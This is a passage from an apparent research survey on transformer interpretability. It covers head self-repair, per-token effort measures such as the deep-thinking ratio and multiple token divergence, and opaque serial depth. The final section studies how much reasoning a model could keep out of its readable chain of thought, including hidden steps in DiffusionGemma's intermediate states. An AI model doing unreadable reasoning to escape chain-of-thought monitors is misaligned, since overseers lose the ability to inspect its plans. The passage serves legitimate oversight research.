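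| Plus backups × negative heads | .754 | .386 |
| Plus all three interactions | .907 | .236 |

The backup interaction is large when both groups are completely removed, but it adds little here because few of the tested combinations come close to removing both. How much an interaction matters therefore depends on which interventions the researcher wants to predict. When all three groups were removed, the separate and pairwise effects left a difference of about 0.32 logits unexplained.

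Compensation of this kind is common. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found compensation when they removed individual heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct effect with its removal effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. The removal effect is how far the logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits but the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.3.

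Some of this compensation happens without another part taking over. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain around 30 per cent of the compensation, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In other cases, a later neuron had been cancelling part of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution.

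A component therefore has no single contribution. In the invented example with an interaction, changing P moves the output by 1.2 logits if Q is intact and by 1.8 if Q has already changed, and both are equally valid measures of P's contribution. Rushing and Nanda point out that if other parts fully compensate for a head with a large direct effect, it is unclear whether to call the head irrelevant or important. Partial compensation may be only a minor problem for a list of the parts that matter to a task, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. It is a more serious problem for a claim that one head contributes twice as much as another.

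### Good control from a mixed measurement

Effects can also guide interventions, so a measurement error can lead to the wrong action. Erramilli could test this with the two hidden Markov models because the probabilities of their hidden states can be calculated exactly from the symbols so far. He used estimates of what the transformer represented about one process to push the transformer's activations towards a target, much as in steering along a trait direction. Across ten estimation methods, larger errors in the estimate went with larger errors in control (rank correlation 0.95).

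He then deliberately mixed some of the other process into both the estimate and the direction of the push. The squared error on the target still fell from 25.0 to 4.8, not far from the 3.6 he got with the exact values. But the measured movement of the state that should have stayed fixed roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. Success on the target is therefore weak evidence of having measured the intended thing. Because he changed the estimate and the push together, we can't tell which of them caused the extra movement.

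### Which components to count

The equation can assign effects only to components that have already been chosen. Erramilli demonstrated this with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer, so that the algorithm inside is known. His program detected the letter A followed by B. A sum of separate effects predicted the result perfectly when the components included the finished "A then B" detector, but explained about half of the variance when they included only the previous letter and the current letter. Adding the product of those two components made the predictions perfect again.

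The transformer was the same in both cases, so whether it contains an interaction depends on how the researcher divides it into parts. Held-out tests can reject a poor list of parts, but here two lists got perfect scores. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders that have dictionaries of different sizes.

The choice of prompts raises a similar problem, because each effect is an average over them. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every prompt.

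A set of effects measured in one model may not carry over to another either, even if both models perform the same task. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models solve the names task with different sets of components. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a score for whether two models use the same method. The score compares the models' activations with those of altered copies that should still work the same way. It averaged 0.73 or higher within each family but only 0.13 between them. Researchers can state effects in logits for both families, but the models may have no corresponding components to compare.

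## Measuring how much work goes into each token

Two models with no components in common still produce text one token at a time, so a quantity defined per token could apply to both. One candidate is effort, since developers would like to know whether a model is working hard on a token or filling in something obvious. To study it, researchers have looked at how much difference the model's depth makes to a prediction. The number of calculations doesn't distinguish hard tokens from obvious ones, because a standard transformer runs every layer for every token, whether it is finishing a stock phrase or writing the answer to a hard sum. The most serial computation an architecture allows doesn't either, because that limit is fixed.

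Two recent measures are meant to capture how much work goes into each token. The deep-thinking ratio depends on how late in the model's layers a prediction takes its final form. Multiple token divergence depends on how much the model's prediction differs from that of a much shallower network. In the papers that introduced these measures, correct answers went with higher ratios but lower divergences, which is odd if both measure effort.

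### Reading a prediction from every layer

A transformer's output matrix normally converts the residual stream into logits only after the last layer. But the stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the matrix after any layer and get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This technique, called the logit lens, gives one prediction per layer, and the later predictions usually resemble the model's output.

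The Jensen–Shannon divergence states how far apart two of these predictions are. For distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is the entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is larger the more uncertain a distribution is. The result equals the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from M. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed 1 bit, which it reaches when the two distributions have no token in common. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in one distribution and 0.5 in the other, with a single alternative, the divergence is 0.15 bits.

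### Finding the tokens that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, combine these two tools into the deep-thinking ratio.

1. Apply the logit lens after every layer.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one.
3. Find the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is at most 0.5. The token settles there.
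4. Call it a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers.

The ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.75, so the threshold must be in bits. In nats the divergence never exceeds 0.69, so every token would have settled at the first layer.

Suppose a model with ten layers has just produced "=" and its final layer assigns nearly all the probability to "13" as the next token. In a model of this size, only layers 9 and 10 count as late.

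| Layer | Probability of "13" | Divergence from final prediction (bits) | Smallest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At layer 8, the average of the two predictions gives "13" a probability of 0.6. If the remaining probability is all on one other token, the entropy is 0.97 bits for the average, 0.72 for layer 8's own prediction and 0 for the final prediction. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the mean of the other two entropies, or 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. The divergence first falls below 0.5 at layer 9, so this is a deep-thinking token.

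The threshold is fairly lenient. When the final prediction is certain, a layer passes as soon as it gives the predicted token a probability of about 30 per cent, even if it gives another token a higher one. Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum to make settling strict, but it doesn't change the result, because the smallest divergence so far first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. If layer 4 had given "13" a probability of 0.4 and later layers had then given it almost none, the token would still have settled at layer 4.

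The readings look sensible in one example, an answer by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 36 layers. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" also settled late at first, but it settled earlier when the model repeated it.

### How well the ratio tracks correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant wrote 25 answers to every question in four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, which come from mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For each variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by ratio into five bins of equal size, computed the accuracy in each bin and correlated accuracy with the ratio. They did the same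 with answer length and several measures of the model's confidence. One of these, self-certainty, is the average divergence between the model's predictions and a distribution that gives every token the same probability.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Lowest of 32 | Negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | −0.657 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | −0.532 | 3 |
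| Shortness of the answer | 0.594 | −0.871 | 3 |
| Low entropy | 0.571 | −0.801 | 4 |

Answer length had an average correlation of −0.594 with accuracy, so longer answers were usually less accurate. The ratio's worst result came from Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, where answers with higher ratios were less often correct and shortness had a correlation of 0.869. Shortness correlated more strongly with accuracy than the ratio did in 12 of the 32 settings. The ratio's lead over self-certainty comes almost entirely from two settings in which self-certainty failed badly. Without them, both averages are 0.68. Avoiding such failures is an advantage, but in the typical setting the ratio did about as well as self-certainty, a confidence score that needs only the model's output.

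All these correlations are high partly because they are calculated from bin averages. If the accuracy in five equal bins is 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66 per cent, the correlation between bin number and accuracy is 1. Yet knowing which bin an answer came from hardly helps to predict whether it is correct, because even in the best bin about a third of the answers are wrong. Across single answers, the correlation between bin number and correctness is about 0.09, so bin number accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The rest is variation between answers in the same bin, which averaging removes.

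Each correlation also uses only five points. Even when two quantities are unrelated, a correlation computed from five points is typically about 0.5 above or below zero. Chen and colleagues averaged their statistics over 30 random seeds, which makes each point less noisy but doesn't add more points. A correlation across individual answers would be easier to interpret, as would a measure of how often choosing by the ratio gives the correct one of two answers to the same question.

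The bins also mix answers to easy and hard questions. If a model's answers to easy questions have higher ratios, the ratio will correlate with accuracy even if it is no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones to the same question. Length could have a similar effect, and none of the 32 correlations controls for it. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS-120B answered one question correctly in 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0 per cent, and incorrectly in 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct answer and about 3,850 in the incorrect one, so the incorrect answer had more than five times as many tokens that supposedly took effort, despite its lower ratio.

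Even a strong correlation with accuracy would not show that the ratio measures effort. A student may get an easy question right without trying, or work hard on a difficult one and fail. Effort should generally rise with difficulty while accuracy falls, so a good measure of effort might well correlate negatively with accuracy across questions. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level, accuracy rose but the ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens, each needing less revision, and conclude that ratios may not be comparable between models or settings.

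### Changing the settings

The size of the ratio depends on the threshold and on which layers count as late. Chen and colleagues varied both for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose clearly with the ratio at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, but the relation was weaker at 0.25. Starting the late region anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent of the way through the network changed the ratios but kept the trend positive. A ratio of 19 per cent therefore can't be interpreted without these settings, though the order of a single model's answers may stay the same when they change.

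The choice of divergence mattered more. On AIME 2025, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 using a distance computed from cosine similarity and −0.698 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative result to numerical instability. But they kept the same settings for all three, and a threshold of 0.5 means something different for each, partly because the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no maximum. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the divergence from that of the threshold.

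In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the ratio to three other models, with 800 problems for each. They kept the values 0.5 and 0.85 but required a prediction to stay close to the final one in every later layer. They also applied the model's final normalisation before the output matrix, which Chen and colleagues' formula omits. Without this normalisation, rescaling the stream can change the intermediate predictions even when the model's output stays the same.

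Yauw and colleagues found that the method marked too many tokens to be useful by itself. They compared these tokens with another set, whose final-layer states were unusually informative about the right answer. Depending on the model and subject, 63 to 94 per cent of the informative tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, but only about 1 to 10 per cent of the deep-thinking tokens were informative. They take this 63 to 94 per cent overlap as evidence that tokens important to reasoning need more computation. But the overlap has to be compared with the share of all tokens that settle late, because if most tokens do, most of any set of tokens will too.

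### Choosing between answers

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to select answers. They generated 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. Comparing answers to the same question avoids part of the problem with the bins. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 94.7 per cent, compared with 92.7 for a vote among all 48 answers and 87.3 for a vote among the shortest half. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the two-point gain over the full vote is less than one question. On HMMT 2025 the selected half and the full set both scored 80.0, and on GPQA-Diamond selecting by self-certainty did best.

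The method used about half as many tokens as the full vote, because Chen and colleagues computed the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each answer and stopped generating the low-scoring answers at that point. A vote among a random half of the answers would also save half the tokens, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

Using the first 50 tokens worked at least as well as using the whole answer, which gave 94.0 per cent on AIME 2025. An average answer to these questions had about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 were less than 1 per cent of it. The opening may indicate whether the model has started on a promising approach, but it can hardly show how much work the model will do on the rest.

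### Does settling late take more work?

A prediction can settle late because the model is still computing, or because the answer is already present in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Suppose two models work out an answer by layer 10 of 36. The first immediately stores it along the direction that the output matrix decodes, while the second stores it along a different direction and converts it in the last layer. Both models take equally long to find the answer, but only the second model's prediction settles late.

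Language models do represent information differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In a version of GPT-Neo, it also gave some tokens systematically too much probability until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's state through a learned conversion:

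logits = W(A h + b),

where h is the state, W is the output matrix, and A and b are a matrix and a bias trained separately for each layer so that the result matches the final output as closely as possible.

The two lenses can give quite different results. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common words dominated the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens. Under the logit lens, most of these predictions were outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens. But switching lenses would not make the ratio a measure of work. Training the tuned lens to match the final output may hide intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues report that it skips them more than the logit lens does.

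The choice of lens may matter less for simpler questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to judge whether a model had already committed to its final answer at each step of its chain of thought. The tuned lens gave the same judgement at least 99.2 per cent of the time. Patchscopes, which decodes a state by inserting it into a separate run of the model, agreed at 75.6 per cent of steps in the middle layers. However, a yes-or-no judgement is not enough to calculate the ratio, which depends on the exact layer at which a prediction crosses a threshold.

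Experiments that skip layers test more directly what the late layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the model computed for later tokens, except for some layers near the top. But layers in the second half mattered as much as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and produces few results that the model reuses. If so, the ratio counts activity in layers that produce little of what later tokens use to solve a problem.

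They also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by how much skipping each layer affects later tokens. It did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question, though they had only 20 examples at each level. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) also found no consistent increase as tasks got harder, from everyday sentence completion to AIME 2024, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the models they came from.

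The results of these measures can depend heavily on the task. One of Hu and colleagues' scores is the layer at which the divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. In one 28-layer model, this was layer 20 on sentence completion, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are somewhat unstable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning, and that the apparent use of depth varied greatly with the task, the metric and the model.

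Training may also affect whether a model adapts its depth to the task. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), models had to follow chains of relations of different lengths. As the chains grew, the models used more layers to combine information from different tokens. Models fine-tuned on the task with few constraints also reached plausible predictions in earlier layers on easier problems, but models fine-tuned to preserve their general language ability did not. Settling depth could therefore reflect difficulty in some models but not others.

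Late revision can be harmful. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave models incorrect worked examples and found that the final layers made their answers worse. Some attention heads copied the false answers from the examples. To support treating late revision as thinking, Chen and colleagues cite DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts the predictions of late and early layers to make answers more factual. But *Steering off Course* (2025) traced DoLa's apparent gains on one test to a scoring error that favoured longer answers. Adding a constant to the final layer's logits, without using any earlier layer, also raised the score.

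### Predicting the model's next hidden state

Another approach starts from the idea that a model is doing something substantial when its internal state changes in ways that are hard to predict. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) added a layer that compresses the model's residual stream. A small network predicts each compressed state from the previous ones. The measure, called PHi loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted distributions of compressed states. It measures the new information at each token in nats.

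In Llama 3.2 3B, PHi loss was higher for unfamiliar literature and code than for random words or for software licences that the model had probably memorised. The ordinary loss did not separate these groups, because random words are hard to predict but contain no pattern to work out. On the MATH benchmark, which rates the difficulty of problems from 1 to 5, PHi loss had a correlation of only 0.079 with difficulty after correction for the ordinary loss. When the model wrote several solutions to a problem, those with higher PHi loss were more likely to be correct.

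PHi loss also rises when a random sequence occurs twice, although copying takes little reasoning, because the model has to carry the first copy through the compressed layer to predict the second. Placing this layer early in the network damaged the model's predictions, so Herrmann and colleagues concentrated on the later positions where the tasks differed most.

### Comparing the model with a shallow shortcut

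Multiple token divergence avoids inserting anything into the model. Some language models have an extra prediction head, which developers can use to speed up text generation. In MiMo-7B the head contains a single transformer block. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, compare its prediction with the full model's:

divergence = D(full model ‖ shallow head),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

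Suppose the text so far is "2 + 3 =". The full model processes "=" through all its layers and predicts "5". The head receives the full model's final state for "3" and the starting list of numbers for "=", and uses one block to make its own prediction. If it also predicts "5" with the same confidence, the divergence is zero, because the full run over "=" added nothing that the head couldn't supply. If the head is less sure of "5" than the full model, the divergence is above zero.

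The head has to see the latest token, because otherwise the divergence also rises when that token is merely informative. For example, a model might be trained on two kinds of text, one random and the other a single repeated token. One token may be enough for the model to recognise which kind it is reading, and its prediction then changes completely, although recognising the text takes almost no work. Herrmann and colleagues compared five tasks in small models trained from scratch. Only one of the tasks required the model to work out an unfamiliar formal language. When the head could see the latest token, the divergence was high for that task and low for the other four, including copying. After correction for the ordinary loss, the divergence also correlated with the complexity of the language (0.524).

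The size of the divergence depends on the head. Herrmann and colleagues trained heads of one, two and three blocks for Mistral 7B, and the average divergence was 0.553, 0.476 and 0.429 nats, respectively. A powerful enough head would bring the divergence to zero for every token. The divergences of two models are therefore comparable only if their heads are equally good shortcuts, which is hard to establish.

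On MATH, the divergence in MiMo-7B correlated with difficulty at 0.179 when the model read the supplied solutions. For solutions it wrote itself, the correlation was 0.199 after correction for the ordinary loss. These figures can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.687 because they come from single solutions rather than bin averages. Difficulty accounts for only about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in the divergence. For solutions written by Mistral 7B, the corrected correlation was 0.05 or less. The ordinary loss in MiMo-7B fell as problems got harder, so the divergence didn't simply reflect the loss.

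Herrmann and colleagues tested how the divergence relates to accuracy by pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Choosing the solution with the lower divergence picked the correct one 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing the one with the lower ordinary loss did better, at 73.3 per cent. When both criteria favoured the same solution, it was correct 80.4 per cent of the time, although these may have been the easier pairs. On school maths problems, choosing by divergence picked the correct solution 66.0 per cent of the time.

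Herrmann and colleagues also used the divergence to influence the model's writing, by shifting its output distribution towards or away from the head's. A slight shift away gave the best overall scores in a creative writing test, but preliminary experiments showed no clear improvement in reasoning. The intervention changes which tokens the model picks but not the work that goes into each prediction, so it can't show whether more work would produce better answers.

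### Why the two measures can disagree

The ratio and the divergence can disagree because the ratio depends on when the prediction becomes readable, while the divergence depends on whether a shallow head could have made the same prediction. After "New", a full model and its shallow head might both predict "York" with certainty, so the divergence is zero. "York" is still a deep-thinking token if the logit lens reveals it only in the last few layers. Conversely, if a model works out a token by the middle of the network but a single block can't predict it, the divergence is high even though the token settles early.

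The tests also differ. Chen and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, while Herrmann and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because selecting answers by high ratio also seemed to help slightly among answers to the same question. The models and problems were also different, and none of these papers computed both measures on the same answers.

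Predictability may explain part of the disagreement. Correct solutions usually had a lower ordinary loss, meaning the model found their tokens easier to predict. A shallow head can often predict such tokens too, which lowers the divergence. But greater confidence may raise the ratio. When a middle layer gives two tokens equal probability, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final prediction is 0.15 bits if the final probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.31 bits if the final prediction is certain. A layer therefore has to come closer to a more confident final prediction before the token settles. Both measures might therefore track confidence. Researchers could test this by comparing answers with the same length and ordinary loss.

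Herrmann and colleagues found a similar conflict between their own two measures, as correct answers had a higher PHi loss but a lower multiple token divergence. They suggest that some models tend to oversimplify problems while others overcomplicate them, so extra computation helps the first kind and accompanies mistakes in the second. The PHi results came from Llama 3.2 3B and the divergence results from MiMo-7B and Mistral 7B, so the difference could come from the models or the measures.

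### Problems with a known number of steps

A better test of effort would use problems whose required work is known in advance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, built such problems to study the number of tokens in a chain of thought. They wrote 40 basic questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. In one question, the model must repeatedly apply the same update to a small table of numbers. The number of updates rises from one to 30 across the versions, so version 20 takes twice as many steps as version 10.

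For a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the number of steps and the length of the reasoning was 0.861 in mathematics, 0.910 in science, 0.151 in code and −0.346 in language. These are also correlations of averages, so they don't measure how closely length follows the work in a single answer. But they relate length to the work required rather than to whether the answer was correct.

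Zhang and colleagues also joined pairs of unrelated questions. If length measures work, the reasoning for the joint question should be about as long as the reasoning for the two separate questions combined. Most models failed this test. In one example with related questions, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring problem but only 817 on a problem that required adding and then squaring.

Researchers could test the deep-thinking ratio and multiple token divergence on the same problems. For the joined questions, they would need totals over all tokens, because a per-token average would not be expected to double when the work doubles. For the versions with more steps, they could compare correct answers only with other correct answers, so that a measure could not pass the test just by tracking accuracy.

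## Measuring how much reasoning could stay hidden

The length of a chain of thought measures only the reasoning a model writes down. Developers also want to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, because they often look for bad behaviour by reading the chain of thought, usually with the help of a second model. If a model could plan something elaborate between one token and the next, the plan might not show in the text.

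While a standard transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, including information that attention heads fetch from other tokens. To get a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token and then read it. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this argument to define a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation between points that a person can read.

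### Depth as the longest path through a circuit

Counting layers would be the simplest way to state depth, but it isn't clear what a layer is. A normalisation step might count as one or as part of another, and an attention layer does more operations in succession than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use circuit depth instead, a concept from the theory of computation. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that carry numbers from the inputs to the outputs without ever looping back. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path. The definition permits two kinds of gate:

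- an operation on two numbers that can be grouped in any order, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two
- a function of one number that consists of mathematically smooth pieces, such as the ReLU.

Depth counts the steps that must happen one after another, so operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because four additions can run at the same time, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

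The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. It does not depend on how the network is written down, so rescaling neurons or rotating the residual stream leaves it unchanged. The definition also needs a limit on size, because a circuit could be a lookup table with an answer for every possible combination of inputs. Such a table has a depth of about n for n inputs, however long the original calculation was, but its number of gates grows like 2ⁿ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose number of gates is polynomial in the number of parameters, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number.

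Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole reply as one large circuit, with a copy of the transformer for each token and wires from each finished token to the later copies. The last step is to mark certain nodes as interpretable, normally the tokens of the prompt and the reply. A search then runs back through the circuit from each marked node, stopping wherever it meets another, and the greatest depth between marked nodes is the opaque serial depth. A 1,000-token reply contains 1,000 copies of the transformer in succession, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single copy.

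Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is almost certainly intractable, because that requires ruling out every shallower one. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit once its large sums are split into additions of two numbers. A low bound guarantees that the minimum depth is low, but a high bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit.

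### From a small network to Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output.

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which gives a depth of 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which gives 4.
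3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which gives 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the true depth is 1. A ReLU network with one input and one output computes a function made of straight pieces, and any such function counts as a single gate under the definition. This shortcut isn't available for a language model, which has many inputs. The example still shows that a bound can be far above the true depth, because the bound is calculated from how the network is built rather than from how much serial work its function requires.

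The same counting works for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and each have a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The initial lookup and the final steps add 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Text length affects the depth only through sums over tokens, so doubling the length adds only 8.

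| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published the program, which works from a model's code and takes a few seconds, while checking a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28 per cent higher because it follows the code literally. For example, if the code adds a bias after a sum, the program counts an extra step, even though the bias could have been included in the sum. Two programmers who write the same function differently could therefore get different bounds, although the definition gives both versions the same depth.

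This makes comparisons between architectures risky. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. It had about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B but a bound of 4,096, and they concluded that such models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But this model had 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000. The same program later gave the opposite order for two Gemma 4 models, with a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger ordinary one. The way the code was written could have partly caused either result.

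### What happens when a model can loop

The measure is more useful for detecting changes in architecture that remove the limit altogether. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the width D, the number of values representing each token.

| Architecture | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
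| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous chain of thought with K steps | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit set by L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next, so a path can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. With L = 26 layers and T = 32,768 tokens, nearly all of the sum L + T comes from the text. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, and nobody could read the states in between, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a model can also store unreadable states and retrieve them in later conversations, the chain has no fixed end.

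Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token, are a milder case. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but a developer could add many more passes without adding weights.

A computation that looks recurrent can have little serial depth. Keeping a running total of 32,768 numbers takes 32,767 successive additions, but adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, gives the same total at a depth of 15. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that something similar applies to Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose hidden state can also be computed in parallel. Its depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's, even when the software runs it one token at a time.

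### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable points

The 1,000-fold increase for a continuous chain of thought depends on the assumption that nobody can read the intermediate states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no exact definition of "interpretable", but they suggest two ways to judge whether a node is interpretable. One is to test whether people, or models used in their place, can answer questions about the computation from the node's contents. The other is to look at how training shaped the node. If it was trained mainly to imitate human text, its contents probably mean what a human reader would think they mean.

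The choice matters a great deal for Google's DiffusionGemma. The model fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another. Each step passes on the current text, which anyone can read, and a list of numbers for each position. This list is an average of the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) for the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the result is 0.6 times the embedding for "cat" plus 0.4 times the embedding for "dog". These averages can carry information that the text leaves out.

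*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) uses the published program to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the model it came from. If the states between steps are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third, still nearly ten times Gemma 4's.

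To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the mixtures. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only of tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. A few tokens per position therefore hold enough information for these tests.

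Engels and colleagues then checked what those tokens were, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent were recognisable guesses even in the first steps, meaning that they matched or resembled the final token at that position or at one within ten places of it. With the eight most likely tokens, many fitted no category, especially in late steps, when the model gave its first choice a high probability and the other seven were probably noise. The researchers say they can't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning.

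In one case, the states between steps showed a reasoning step that was missing from the finished text. The model had to continue a number sequence while replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and replaced it only after these had settled. However, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on existing tests of how well a monitor can infer a model's reasoning from its full response. These tests may measure little of the reasoning within a canvas, because the responses span many canvases and DiffusionGemma passes ordinary text between them, like any other model.

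Sheffield and colleagues put the same model in the high-depth category. They welcome attempts to decode its states but expect decoding to become less effective as models grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count a chain of thought made of token mixtures as readable, because the mixtures are still built from tokens and training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because the model's initial training did not include such mixtures. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, the two judgements give depths that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

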